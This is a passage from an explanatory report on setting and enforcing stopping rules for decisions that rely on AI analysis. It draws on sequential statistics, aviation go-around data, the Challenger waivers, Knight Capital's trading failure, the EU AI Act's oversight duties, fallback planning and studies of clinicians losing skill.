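Researchers have tested premortems more directly. *The premortem* summarises a 2010 experiment in which Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. Their confidence also recovered most after they suggested solutions, which is a good reason to write the abort criteria before discussing fixes. *Improving Planning* reports three further experiments. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises after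 a premortem than after the standard military review, and took no longer. A premortem produced no more reasons for failure than imagining the worst case among 72 people assessing an engineering plan, but it produced more among 82 people assessing a less familiar plan. Gandhi (2021), who ran four studies of premortems and similar exercises, recommends caution until researchers understand their side effects.

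None of this research tested whether the resulting criteria stopped a bad decision. An assumptions check or a premortem is worth doing mainly because it takes an hour or two and may turn up something nobody had thought of. The team should then keep only a few of the signs it finds as criteria, because each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If ten independent criteria each have a 2% chance of a false alarm, a sound decision has an 18% chance of setting off at least one.

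### Why frequent looks cause false stops

Checking one criterion many times has a similar effect. Suppose doctors are comparing two equally good treatments and will end the trial if the difference is significant at the 5% level. If they check the results once, chance alone will produce a difference that large, and so a false stop, 5% of the time. If they check five times at equal intervals, the risk rises to about 14%, because each check is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant difference. A manager who checks a pilot every Monday and cancels it after the first bad week has the same problem.

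Medical statisticians deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. The table shows how small the *p*-value must be to stop a trial under two common rules. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Look | Same limit each time | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
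| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Overall risk of a false stop | 14% | 5% | At most 5.4% |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule is extremely strict at first, when a handful of patients can change the result, and relaxes as data accumulate. The Haybittle-Peto rule uses the same very strict limit for every interim look at the data, which makes it easier to explain and to apply if the number of looks changes. Under both rules, the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would have been without the earlier looks.

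Such strictness suits a claim that a treatment works, but a monitoring board may reasonably stop a trial on weaker evidence if patients seem to be dying from the treatment. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Kaplan and Irvin list among the few that found significant harm, tested drugs that reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which doctors expected to save lives. The trial stopped two of the drugs in 1989, and by the final count 63 of the 755 patients assigned to them had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A criterion based on heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful, so choosing what to measure mattered even more than choosing the limit.

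### Counting errors one at a time

An organisation that learns fairly quickly whether each AI analysis was right can update its evidence after every case. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this called the *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose the manufacturer can tolerate an error rate of 2% but not 6%. It accepts a 5% risk of stopping a system that errs 2% of the time, and a 5% risk of passing one that errs 6% of the time.

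Staff keep a running score that starts at 1 and measures how much better the results fit a 6% error rate than a 2% one. An error is three times as likely at 6%, so each error multiplies the score by 3. A correct analysis is slightly less likely at 6%, so each one multiplies the score by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959. After *k* errors in *n* cases the score is

3ᵏ × 0.959ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The firm stops using the system if the score reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts it if the score falls to 1/19. Three errors and eight correct analyses give 27 × 0.959⁸, or about 19.3, so the firm stops. With a ninth correct analysis before the third error, the score would be only 18.6 and the test would continue. In practice, staff can forget the formula and follow a short rule:

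- Stop at three errors within the first 11 cases, four within the first 38 or five within the first 66.
- Accept after 71 cases without an error, or 99 cases with one.
- Otherwise, keep counting.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 140 cases on average if the true error rate is 2% and about 100 if it is 6%. A test with the same risks that counted errors only at the end would need about 260. The saving is largest when the error rate is very high. If a broken data feed makes half the analyses false, the firm has a 97% chance of stopping within 11 cases.

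Accepting the system doesn't prove that its error rate is 2%. After 71 cases without an error, by the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test can also run long if the true rate is between the two limits. At 3.7%, it takes roughly 190 cases on average, so the firm should decide beforehand what to do if it reaches, say, 300 cases without a decision.

Starting a new test each time the last one ends brings back the problem of repeated looks. If the manufacturer did this across all 20,000 yearly screenings, it would run about 140 tests a year on a system with a 2% error rate, and about seven of them would end in a false stop. For routine monitoring, the firm would want a much lower risk of a false stop per test. Like the rule of three, the calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so three errors from one stale article are weak evidence about the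 other suppliers.

### Moving the threshold with the harm

The 5% risks are only a convention. A false stop and a missed error rarely do equal harm, and the threshold should reflect the difference. Let *P* be the probability that an analysis is wrong, *F* the harm from a false stop and *M* the harm from acting on a wrong analysis. Stopping has an expected harm of (1 − *P*) × *F*, and going ahead has an expected harm of *P* × *M*. Stopping is better when

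*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If dropping a sound foundry would cost the manufacturer $100,000, and staying with a failing one would halt production and cost $300,000, the firm should ignore the warning only if it is more than 75% sure that the warning is wrong. If it keeps six weeks of spare housings, staying with a failing foundry might cost just $25,000, and the threshold falls to 20%. Buying spare stock therefore lets the firm reject an analysis with much less evidence that it is wrong. With the Chinese ship, wrongly rejecting the analysis would have let the cargo travel on, perhaps to a port where somebody could inspect it, while a mistaken boarding might have started a conflict, so even a small doubt was enough reason not to board.

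The same reasoning changes the limits in the sequential test:

| Which mistake is worse | Risk of a false stop | Risk of passing a bad system | Stop at | Accept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 3 errors in 11 cases or 4 in 38 | 71 cases without an error |
| Passing a bad system | 10% | 1% | 3 in 27 or 4 in 54 | 108 cases without an error |
| A false stop | 1% | 10% | 5 in 28 or 6 in 56 | 56 cases without an error |

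The risk to patients' lives isn't enough reason for a hospital to choose the second row, because switching off a good sepsis alert may also lead to deaths. The hospital has to estimate the harm from keeping a bad alert and the harm from switching off a good one, including how well its staff would recognise sepsis without the alert.

An organisation can also use two thresholds. The manufacturer might pause new contracts after two errors in the first 20 cases and withdraw the system only when it reaches the stricter limit. The pause would interrupt about 6% of systems with a 2% error rate and 34% of those with a 6% rate. This rule would be a poor basis for abandoning a system but is reasonable for a pause of a few days. During the pause, the system can keep running silently while staff check whether the two errors had the same cause.

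## Why are stopping rules ignored, and what makes them hold?

People can ignore even a well-written abort criterion, as officials reportedly did with warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Nobody has counted how often organisations ignore such criteria when they use AI analysis, but airlines have used flight recorder data for decades to count landings that crews should have abandoned.

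### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Airlines set limits on a landing aircraft's speed, flight path and rate of descent, and specify the position of its flaps and wheels. The aircraft must meet these requirements by a fixed height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it doesn't, the approach is *unstable* and the crew should *go around*, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again.

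*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95% to 97% of those to a landing. In 1,000 flights, 35 to 40 crews should abandon the landing and go around because of an unstable approach, but only one or two do.

Most continued unstable approaches end without trouble, which makes the rule look too strict. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) estimates that continuing makes an adverse event (usually a hard or late landing or a tail strike) 80 to 100 times more likely. Suppose such events follow one stable approach in 10,000 (an invented figure) and about one continued unstable approach in 110. A pilot who makes 400 landings a year would have about 15 unstable approaches, and could continue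 them all for seven years before the first adverse event.

The first bad result may also be fatal. In 2011, an airliner came in high, fast and off course at Resolute Bay, in the Arctic (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, 2014). The crew continued the approach, and by the time they tried to abandon the landing, it was too late to avoid hitting the ground. Twelve of the 15 people aboard died.

Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots for the Foundation's project to find out why crews continue. They randomly assigned pilots who had recently done both a go-around and an unstable landing to recall one or the other, so that the two groups would be similar. Those recalling a go-around rated the danger at 4.2 out of 6, compared with 2.4 for a landing. Fewer than half of those recalling a landing said the crew had discussed going around. Fatigue, confidence in flying the manoeuvre and pressure from the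 company hardly differed between the groups.

Memory may exaggerate the gap, because an approach that ended safely probably seems less dangerous afterwards. The go-arounds also involved more wind shear, poor visibility and slippery runways, so the pilots were partly responding to real differences in risk. But the pilots who had landed tended to agree that they shouldn't have, and to see their company's criteria as unrealistic.

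Pilots had little fear of punishment for stopping. Only 3% to 7% said their company reprimanded crews for going around. But no more than half said it reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, so crews could often continue without being punished. Many managers didn't know how bad the problem was. Of 128 surveyed, 32% claimed to know how often crews across the industry followed the rule, and the estimates managers gave averaged 20%, about seven times the true rate.

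### Would a more lenient limit work better?

Blajev and Curtis suggest turning the limits at 1,000 and 500 feet into targets and requiring the crew to go around if the aircraft is still unstable at 300 feet. Pilots would have more reason to respect the 300-foot limit and would make fewer unnecessary go-arounds. Avoiding those matters because crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits.

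They also want the pilot monitoring the approach to say at each height whether it is stable. Under many current procedures, this pilot speaks only when something is wrong, so silence could mean that the approach is fine, that the pilot missed a problem, or that a junior pilot was afraid to mention one.

Two Canadian airlines tried versions of these ideas. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes a firm limit at 200 feet and claims 74% fewer landings from unstable approaches, but the rates on its slides fell from 1.10 to 0.36, a drop of 67%. Some of that drop must come from the new definition, because an approach that becomes stable at 250 feet no longer counts as unstable. Pilots also seem to have flown better, since the rate of high-speed landings fell from 1.58 to 0.31. But the change coincided with the pandemic, when there was less traffic.

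Managers at Porter Airlines introduced spoken checks at 500 and 100 feet and promised not to blame pilots for going around. Gronlund reports in *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes* that go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. Neither airline had a comparison group.

Broader go-around rates have barely changed. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG)* (2022), using data from 2015 to 2018, found that crews went around after 3% of unstable approaches and 16% of the worst ones. It also found large differences between airlines, and Blajev and Curtis heard from a couple of airlines whose crews nearly always complied. Human nature alone therefore can't explain the low average.

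In August 2026, the Civil Aviation Authority warned that British data showed an increase in unstable approaches that crews continued to landing. It is more cautious about lower height limits, because a crew that has until 500 feet to stabilise a visual approach may rush it and then have less time to go around. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) attributes these landings to deliberate non-compliance, poor teamwork or weak leadership by the captain. The survey suggests that many cases were less deliberate, because the crew saw little danger and nobody raised the question of going around.

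### Defending one's own decision

A manager who chose a course of action has another reason to continue it, because stopping means admitting a mistake. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing choice *escalation of commitment*. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students played an executive giving research money to one of a company's two divisions. Some made the first choice themselves, and others read that a predecessor had made it. They then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division about $9 million.

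Later researchers have had trouble replicating Staw's escalation finding. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw, and *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists another attempt with mixed results. However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues linked escalation to both responsibility for the first decision and money already spent. The effect is probably real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to explain every ignored stopping rule.

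Giving the decision to someone new may not prevent escalation either. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2009 that people who hadn't made the original choice also escalated if they would have chosen the same option. If the head of purchasing and the finance director both wanted to replace the foundry from the start, moving the decision from one to the other would achieve little.

### Six waivers before *Challenger*

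On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped past a seal in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA already had a stopping rule for problems with these seals.

After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main seal in a booster joint and damaged its backup. A different joint with the same kind of seal later failed on *Challenger*. That summer, NASA imposed a *launch constraint*, which barred the shuttle from flying until engineers resolved the problem or a manager formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row.

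All six shuttles came back, but this was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, six in a row would still return safely 53% of the time (0.9⁶). By the exact version of the rule of three, six safe flights are consistent with a risk as high as 39% per flight. Several boosters also came back with further seal damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term *normalisation of deviance* for how people come to treat a departure from the rules as normal because nothing terrible has followed. Blajev and Curtis use the same term for unstable approaches.

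The waivers were also hard to see. The commission found that the senior managers who approved the last launch didn't know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Mulloy testified that, shortly before the launch, staff had mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it didn't appear as an open constraint in the final review.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, testified that they had been asked to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. That reversal mattered because they had too little data to prove either.

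### What makes a rule hold

One remedy is to let people with little stake in continuing decide when to stop. In large medical trials, a *data monitoring committee* of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results while the people running the trial do not. Pfizer had spent about $800 million developing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, when the committee for its trial of 15,000 patients found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 among the rest. On 2 December 2006, two days after Pfizer's chief executive had praised the drug to investors, the committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer did so that day.

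This is a single striking case, and nobody has randomly assigned trials to have a committee or not. Such committees usually only make recommendations, but a company that ignored one of these would have to explain itself to regulators and patients' families. In an office, an outside reviewer has similar power only if the contract can't go ahead without their signature.

*Automatic stops* remove the need for anyone to act. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended orders. Staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no control that would have stopped the orders once its holdings passed a set limit.

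A badly designed automatic stop can cause harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders apparently rushed to sell before trading was halted, and the market closed early twice in four days. Regulators then suspended the rule. An automatic stop also needs a condition that a computer can measure. Purchasing software can block a contract until someone has entered the bank's reply, but it can't judge whether the reply is reassuring.

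Where people need to keep some discretion, an organisation can make stopping the default. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two American hospitals. When clinicians ordered two drugs that are dangerous together, some saw an ordinary warning and others saw a near-complete block, which they could bypass only by qualifying for an exception or contacting the pharmacy. They dropped the order after 57% of the blocks and 14% of the warnings. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

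A waiver should also expire unless someone renews it. Loeb and colleagues (2008) tested a related idea with 692 hospital patients who had urinary catheters. In one group, nurses could remove the catheter without waiting for a doctor's order once the patient no longer met written criteria. Those patients had about 1.7 fewer days of unnecessary catheter use, but no fewer urinary infections. Expiry was not enough in the case of *Challenger*, because each of Mulloy's waivers covered only one flight and the next one was just as easy to get. Renewing a waiver therefore has to be harder than getting the first one.

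Finally, people who call a halt need *protection*. The Civil Aviation Authority says airlines should support crews who go around and never penalise them. Porter's results fit this advice, but the airline changed its spoken checks at the same time, so we can't tell whether the promise made the difference. Since few pilots in the Foundation's survey expected a reprimand for going around, protection alone would probably change little where people don't notice the danger. It should matter more in places like the children's hospital where Brooke Levitt doubted the dose but didn't want to interrupt a busy colleague.

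### When going on is right

Rigid rules can do harm, as the blocked prescriptions did. In medical trials, stopping early can also distort the evidence. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 similar trials that weren't stopped early, and found that the stopped trials showed much larger benefits on average. Circumstances can also change. A supplier that met every financial criterion on Monday may lose its factory to a fire on Tuesday, and it would be careless for a purchasing manager to keep ordering just because the written rule requires it.

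It is better to discover in rehearsal that a rule stops work that could safely continue. In July 1969, NASA's flight controllers called off a simulated moon landing after the spacecraft's computer raised an unfamiliar alarm. Their instructors told them afterwards that they could have continued, and the controllers then worked out which alarms required an abort. When similar alarms sounded during the real Apollo 11 landing, the controllers had already corrected the rule, so they could quickly tell the crew to continue and didn't need a waiver.

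Rehearsals won't find every exception, so an organisation needs a waiver process that is slower than obeying the rule but still usable. The Civil Aviation Authority has a good test for exceptions. A captain may continue an unstable approach, but should be able to name "a specific, identifiable hazard" that makes going around more dangerous on that occasion. Discomfort with the manoeuvre or schedule pressure does not count.

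Suppose that the foundry has shown six months of cash, so the manufacturer's criterion requires it to resume orders, but the head of purchasing still wants to sign with the competitor. Her waiver might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specific hazard of obeying the rule | The foundry's only furnace failed its safety inspection yesterday |
| Evidence from outside the AI system | The inspector's report, attached |
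| Signature | Finance director, whose budget would bear the loss |
| Limit on the harm | A three-month contract instead of two years |
| Expiry | Ten working days, if nobody has signed the contract by then |
| Who is told | Everyone who must approve the contract, and the board in its monthly list |

She could finish this in an hour if the hazard is real. If her only reason is that the AI page seemed convincing, she will struggle to fill in the first two rows. A second waiver of the same criterion could go to the chief executive, and a third could require the firm to stop or publicly rewrite the criterion. Under that rule, the people who didn't know about Mulloy's first waiver would have had to discuss his third.

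The firm should also record what happened after each waiver. If 18 of 20 turn out well, the criterion may be too strict. That inference is reasonable when the risk is a late delivery, but not when it is a disaster, because even 20 safe results out of 20 are consistent with a risk of up to about 14% each time. The same record should include criteria that managers ignored without a waiver, because if the firm counts only signed waivers, managers can improve the figures by skipping the form.

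People will fill in the form honestly only if a reasonable waiver that turns out badly doesn't end their career. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro points out that armed forces already distinguish between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and suggests applying the same distinctions to people who build and buy military AI. A firm could forgive someone whose documented waiver proved wrong and discipline someone who bypassed the criterion without one.

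### Rules from inside and outside

An organisation can also drop its own rule. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to pause developing more powerful AI if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That may be correct, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. Critics say a promise to stop is worth little if the company can drop it when competition makes it hard to keep.

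Laws are harder for a company to waive. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring and in judging individuals' credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse outputs, and halt a system safely with a stop button or something similar.

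Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. The Act does not specify an error rate at which this duty begins. A written abort criterion gives a hospital or employer a clearer point at which to suspend the system. Once the system crosses that threshold, an internal waiver would not remove the legal duty to suspend it.

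These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. They would not cover most of the decisions described so far. The Act exempts military systems, and its credit rules protect individuals, so a prediction about a foundry's bankruptcy would probably fall outside them.

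In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Software can be exempt if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The agency therefore recommends that developers explain the software's purpose, data, method and known limits in plain language. When a decision is urgent, doctors may not have time for this review, so the exemption generally doesn't apply. But the guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at developers. It doesn't specify when a hospital must switch off a failing sepsis alert, so the hospital has to set that limit itself.

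## What takes over when the AI analysis is withdrawn?

A hospital that switches off a failing sepsis alert still has to find the patients with sepsis. It has a fallback if its nurses go back to checking every patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure on a schedule. But if they have become used to waiting for the alert, switching it off may do more harm than leaving it on. Managers who know this will hesitate to switch it off, even when a good abort criterion has been met.

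### Rejecting an answer doesn't supply a better one

In Tan's framework, published in October 2026, rejecting an AI answer doesn't guarantee a sound replacement, so an organisation needs separate evidence that its fallback works.

Tan also calculates when a gated AI system does better than the process it replaced. He assumes that the fallback handles the rejected cases as well as the old process would have. Without that assumption, the change in the share of correct decisions is

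*a* × (*m* − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × (*f* − *g*)

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI's answer, *e* is the AI's error rate on those cases, and *m* is the old process's error rate on the same cases. The fallback gets a share *f* of the rejected cases right, and the old process would have got a share *g* of them right.

Suppose the manufacturer accepts 90% of its AI pages. The AI is wrong about 1% of those suppliers, and the old credit checks would have been wrong about 3%, so overall accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points. The rejected 10% are probably the harder cases. Experienced credit analysts would have got 80% of them right, but the current staff are out of practice and get 60%, which lowers overall accuracy by 2.0 points. The firm now makes slightly more mistakes than before it bought the system, even though the AI is more accurate than the old checks on the suppliers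 whose pages are accepted.

### Four kinds of fallback

| Fallback | In the foundry case | What must be ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous manual method | An analyst reads the accounts and phones the bank | Trained people with access to the records | It is slow, and skills may fade |
| Simple fixed rule | Keep the supplier and sign nothing longer than three months | A rule written beforehand | It ignores the details of the case |
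| Second system built on other data | A score based on payment records instead of news | A working data feed and a silent trial of its own | It may share a source with the first system |
| Postponement | Decide in two weeks | A deadline and a person responsible for the case | Delay may do harm |

A fixed rule works best when none of its possible mistakes does much damage. The fallback in the Oralytics toothbrushing study chose at random among the available options, according to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*. An unnecessary reminder to brush one's teeth is harmless, but choosing a sepsis treatment at random could seriously harm the patient.

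A second AI system can be a poor substitute for the first. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found they often made the same mistakes, and that the larger, more accurate models did so even when different companies had built them. The second system therefore needs different data, and it shouldn't share equipment with the first. In the pilot of MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use, the developers ran the algorithm and the software that delivered its messages on one machine, and memory problems crashed both.

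### When staff can handle 150 cases out of 1,000

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases a day and the staff can handle 150 without it. If the staff take cases as they arrive, 850 a day are left over, and five days without the system create a backlog of 4,250. If the restored system can process 1,200 cases a day, it can clear only 200 old cases a day alongside the new ones, so the backlog lasts just over 21 more working days.

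A better plan sorts the cases before anything goes wrong:

| Cases a day | Kind of case | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The commitment point is today, or delay would do serious harm | Staff |
| 600 | The decision is easy to reverse | The fixed rule |
| 300 | The decision can wait ten working days | Staff, when they reach it in the queue |

The staff use their remaining 50 places a day for the oldest cases in the queue. This works for 12 working days, but cases start to miss their deadlines on the thirteenth. The plan should therefore specify what the firm will do by then, such as borrowing staff, applying the fixed rule to more cases or turning new ones away.

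Staff can't use the AI's risk scores to choose the 150 cases, since those scores may be wrong too. Due dates and contract lengths are safer criteria. If more than 150 cases are urgent, staff should start with those where an hour of work prevents the most harm. A ten-minute check that prevents an expected loss of $500 is a better use of time than an hour-long check that prevents a loss of $2,000.

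The firm may also be able to stop only part of the system. If the fault affects only family firms, staff can take all 120 of those cases a day while the AI handles the rest. But somebody first has to work out which cases the fault affects, so it is safer to stop everything and then restart the parts that prove sound.

### Do people lose the skill?

The figure of 150 may be too high if staff have spent two years reading AI pages. The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

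*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 colonoscopies from the three months before an AI system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

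The drop may have had other causes. The later patients differed somewhat from the earlier ones, and although the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, others may remain. The clinics' workload also rose, from 795 examinations to 1,382 (counting those done with and without AI), because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Busy doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which could have greatly affected detection.

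The results *with* AI also make lost skill a less certain explanation. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had it. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a change in patients or workload that lowered detection whether or not doctors used AI.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss in detection. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of patients in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in the Polish study may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other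 days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss. Among the six experienced doctors, detection fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the confidence interval allows for a true rate as low as about 23% in the last phase. The seven less experienced doctors had up to two more years of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

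Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady after the AI system was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, though the doctors' growing experience could again have offset a loss of skill. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of declining clinical skill only in the Polish study. These findings don't establish that an organisation's staff will lose their skills, but they are enough reason to measure those skills.

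### Drills and regular work without AI

The usual advice is to practise working without AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice and warns of "never-skilling", when people start using AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. Periodic practice can't restore a skill that new staff never had, so they should work on some cases manually before they use AI.

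There is little evidence that practising without AI preserves skill. The doctors in Poland were still doing 47% of their examinations unaided, so if AI caused the drop there, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it.

Research on pilots suggests which skills to practise. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. In purchasing, a drill should test whether people can judge a supplier from raw accounts, not just whether they can find the old form.

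Drills can also expose practical gaps. Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 safety reports that mentioned a failure of hospitals' electronic records. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the backup procedures or the hospital had none. Half a day with the AI switched off would show whether people still have the bank's phone number and a working password. It would also show how many cases they can handle, which is a better basis for a plan than a manager's estimate of 150.

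Regular work without AI gives a firm more data than an occasional drill. A firm with 1,000 cases a day could send 20 of them, chosen at random, to staff who can't see the AI's answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one, it would need about 820 of these cases from each period it compares, which would take about two months to collect. A yearly drill of 50 cases would probably miss the drop. The firm should collect the first set before it introduces the AI, because it can't measure its staff's original skill later.

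### How Knight Capital's rollback made things worse

Reverting to the previous version of the software is often the quickest fallback, but the saved copy may no longer be safe to use. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million to faulty trading software in 2012, and an attempt to revert to an earlier version caused part of the problem.

In the days before the failure, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested Power Peg since. The new code also reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on.

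When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. It sent millions of unwanted orders in response to 212 customer orders.

Knight's engineers searched for the cause while trading continued and the firm lost an average of $10 million a minute. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so those servers began running Power Peg too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight.

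The engineers restored old code that had been safe only because no order carried the marker, and now some did. Knight could have caught this by first testing the old code with the kind of orders it received that day, or by restoring it on one server before the others. A manual fallback can go out of date in the same way. For example, the manufacturer's old credit check might require a rating that the firm no longer buys.

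Disconnecting the order system would have been safer than repairing it during trading. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. Whoever has the authority to order a stop also needs to know which switch to use and what state the system will be in afterwards.

### Can the AI system choose the fallback itself?

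Some organisations let software decide when to use the fallback. *Typed decision models* are AI models that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer's request to a particular department. The list often includes "other", which sends the request to a person or a more capable model. In October, Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested whether four such models chose "other" when their instructions required it (*Lost in the Fallback*, 2026).

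Each model classified the same text under two arrangements. In one, the correct category had its own option, and in the other, only the fallback covered it. The researchers also described the fallback in two equivalent ways, by listing the categories it covered or by defining it as everything the other options left out. The models got all four versions right for 18.2% to 81.0% of the texts, depending on the model and the set of texts.

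Misunderstanding the text doesn't explain all the errors. One model, Intern-Decision, had correctly classified 329 questions in a separate task. It chose correctly 97.9% of the time when those questions had their own option and the fallback covered everything else, but only 23.1% of the time when they belonged in the fallback. Another model, JevK5, made many such errors even when the researchers gave it the correct category.

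The models did even worse when they had to weigh costs. Xie and colleagues gave them quality estimates for a fast model and a slow one, the extra cost of the slow one, and a rule for choosing between them. None of the four models followed the rule correctly at both cost settings for any question. Two of them made no mistakes once the researchers did the arithmetic for them.

It therefore seems wiser to put the fallback rule in ordinary software. When Intern-Decision only had to name the category and a fixed table routed the question, the share of questions handled correctly under both arrangements rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. But classification errors still sent 22.8% of the questions that had their own option to the fallback. At that rate, 228 of 1,000 ordinary cases a day would go to staff who can handle 150. The tests used small models, so larger ones may do better. A firm can run the same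 test on its own system before relying on it.

### Recalling an analysis that people have already used

A fallback handles new cases, but earlier decisions may still rest on the false analysis, and correcting that analysis doesn't correct the documents that repeat it. If a false claim starts in one document, and each new document containing it leads to two more the following week, there are 15 after three weeks. Withdrawing the first leaves 14 in use.

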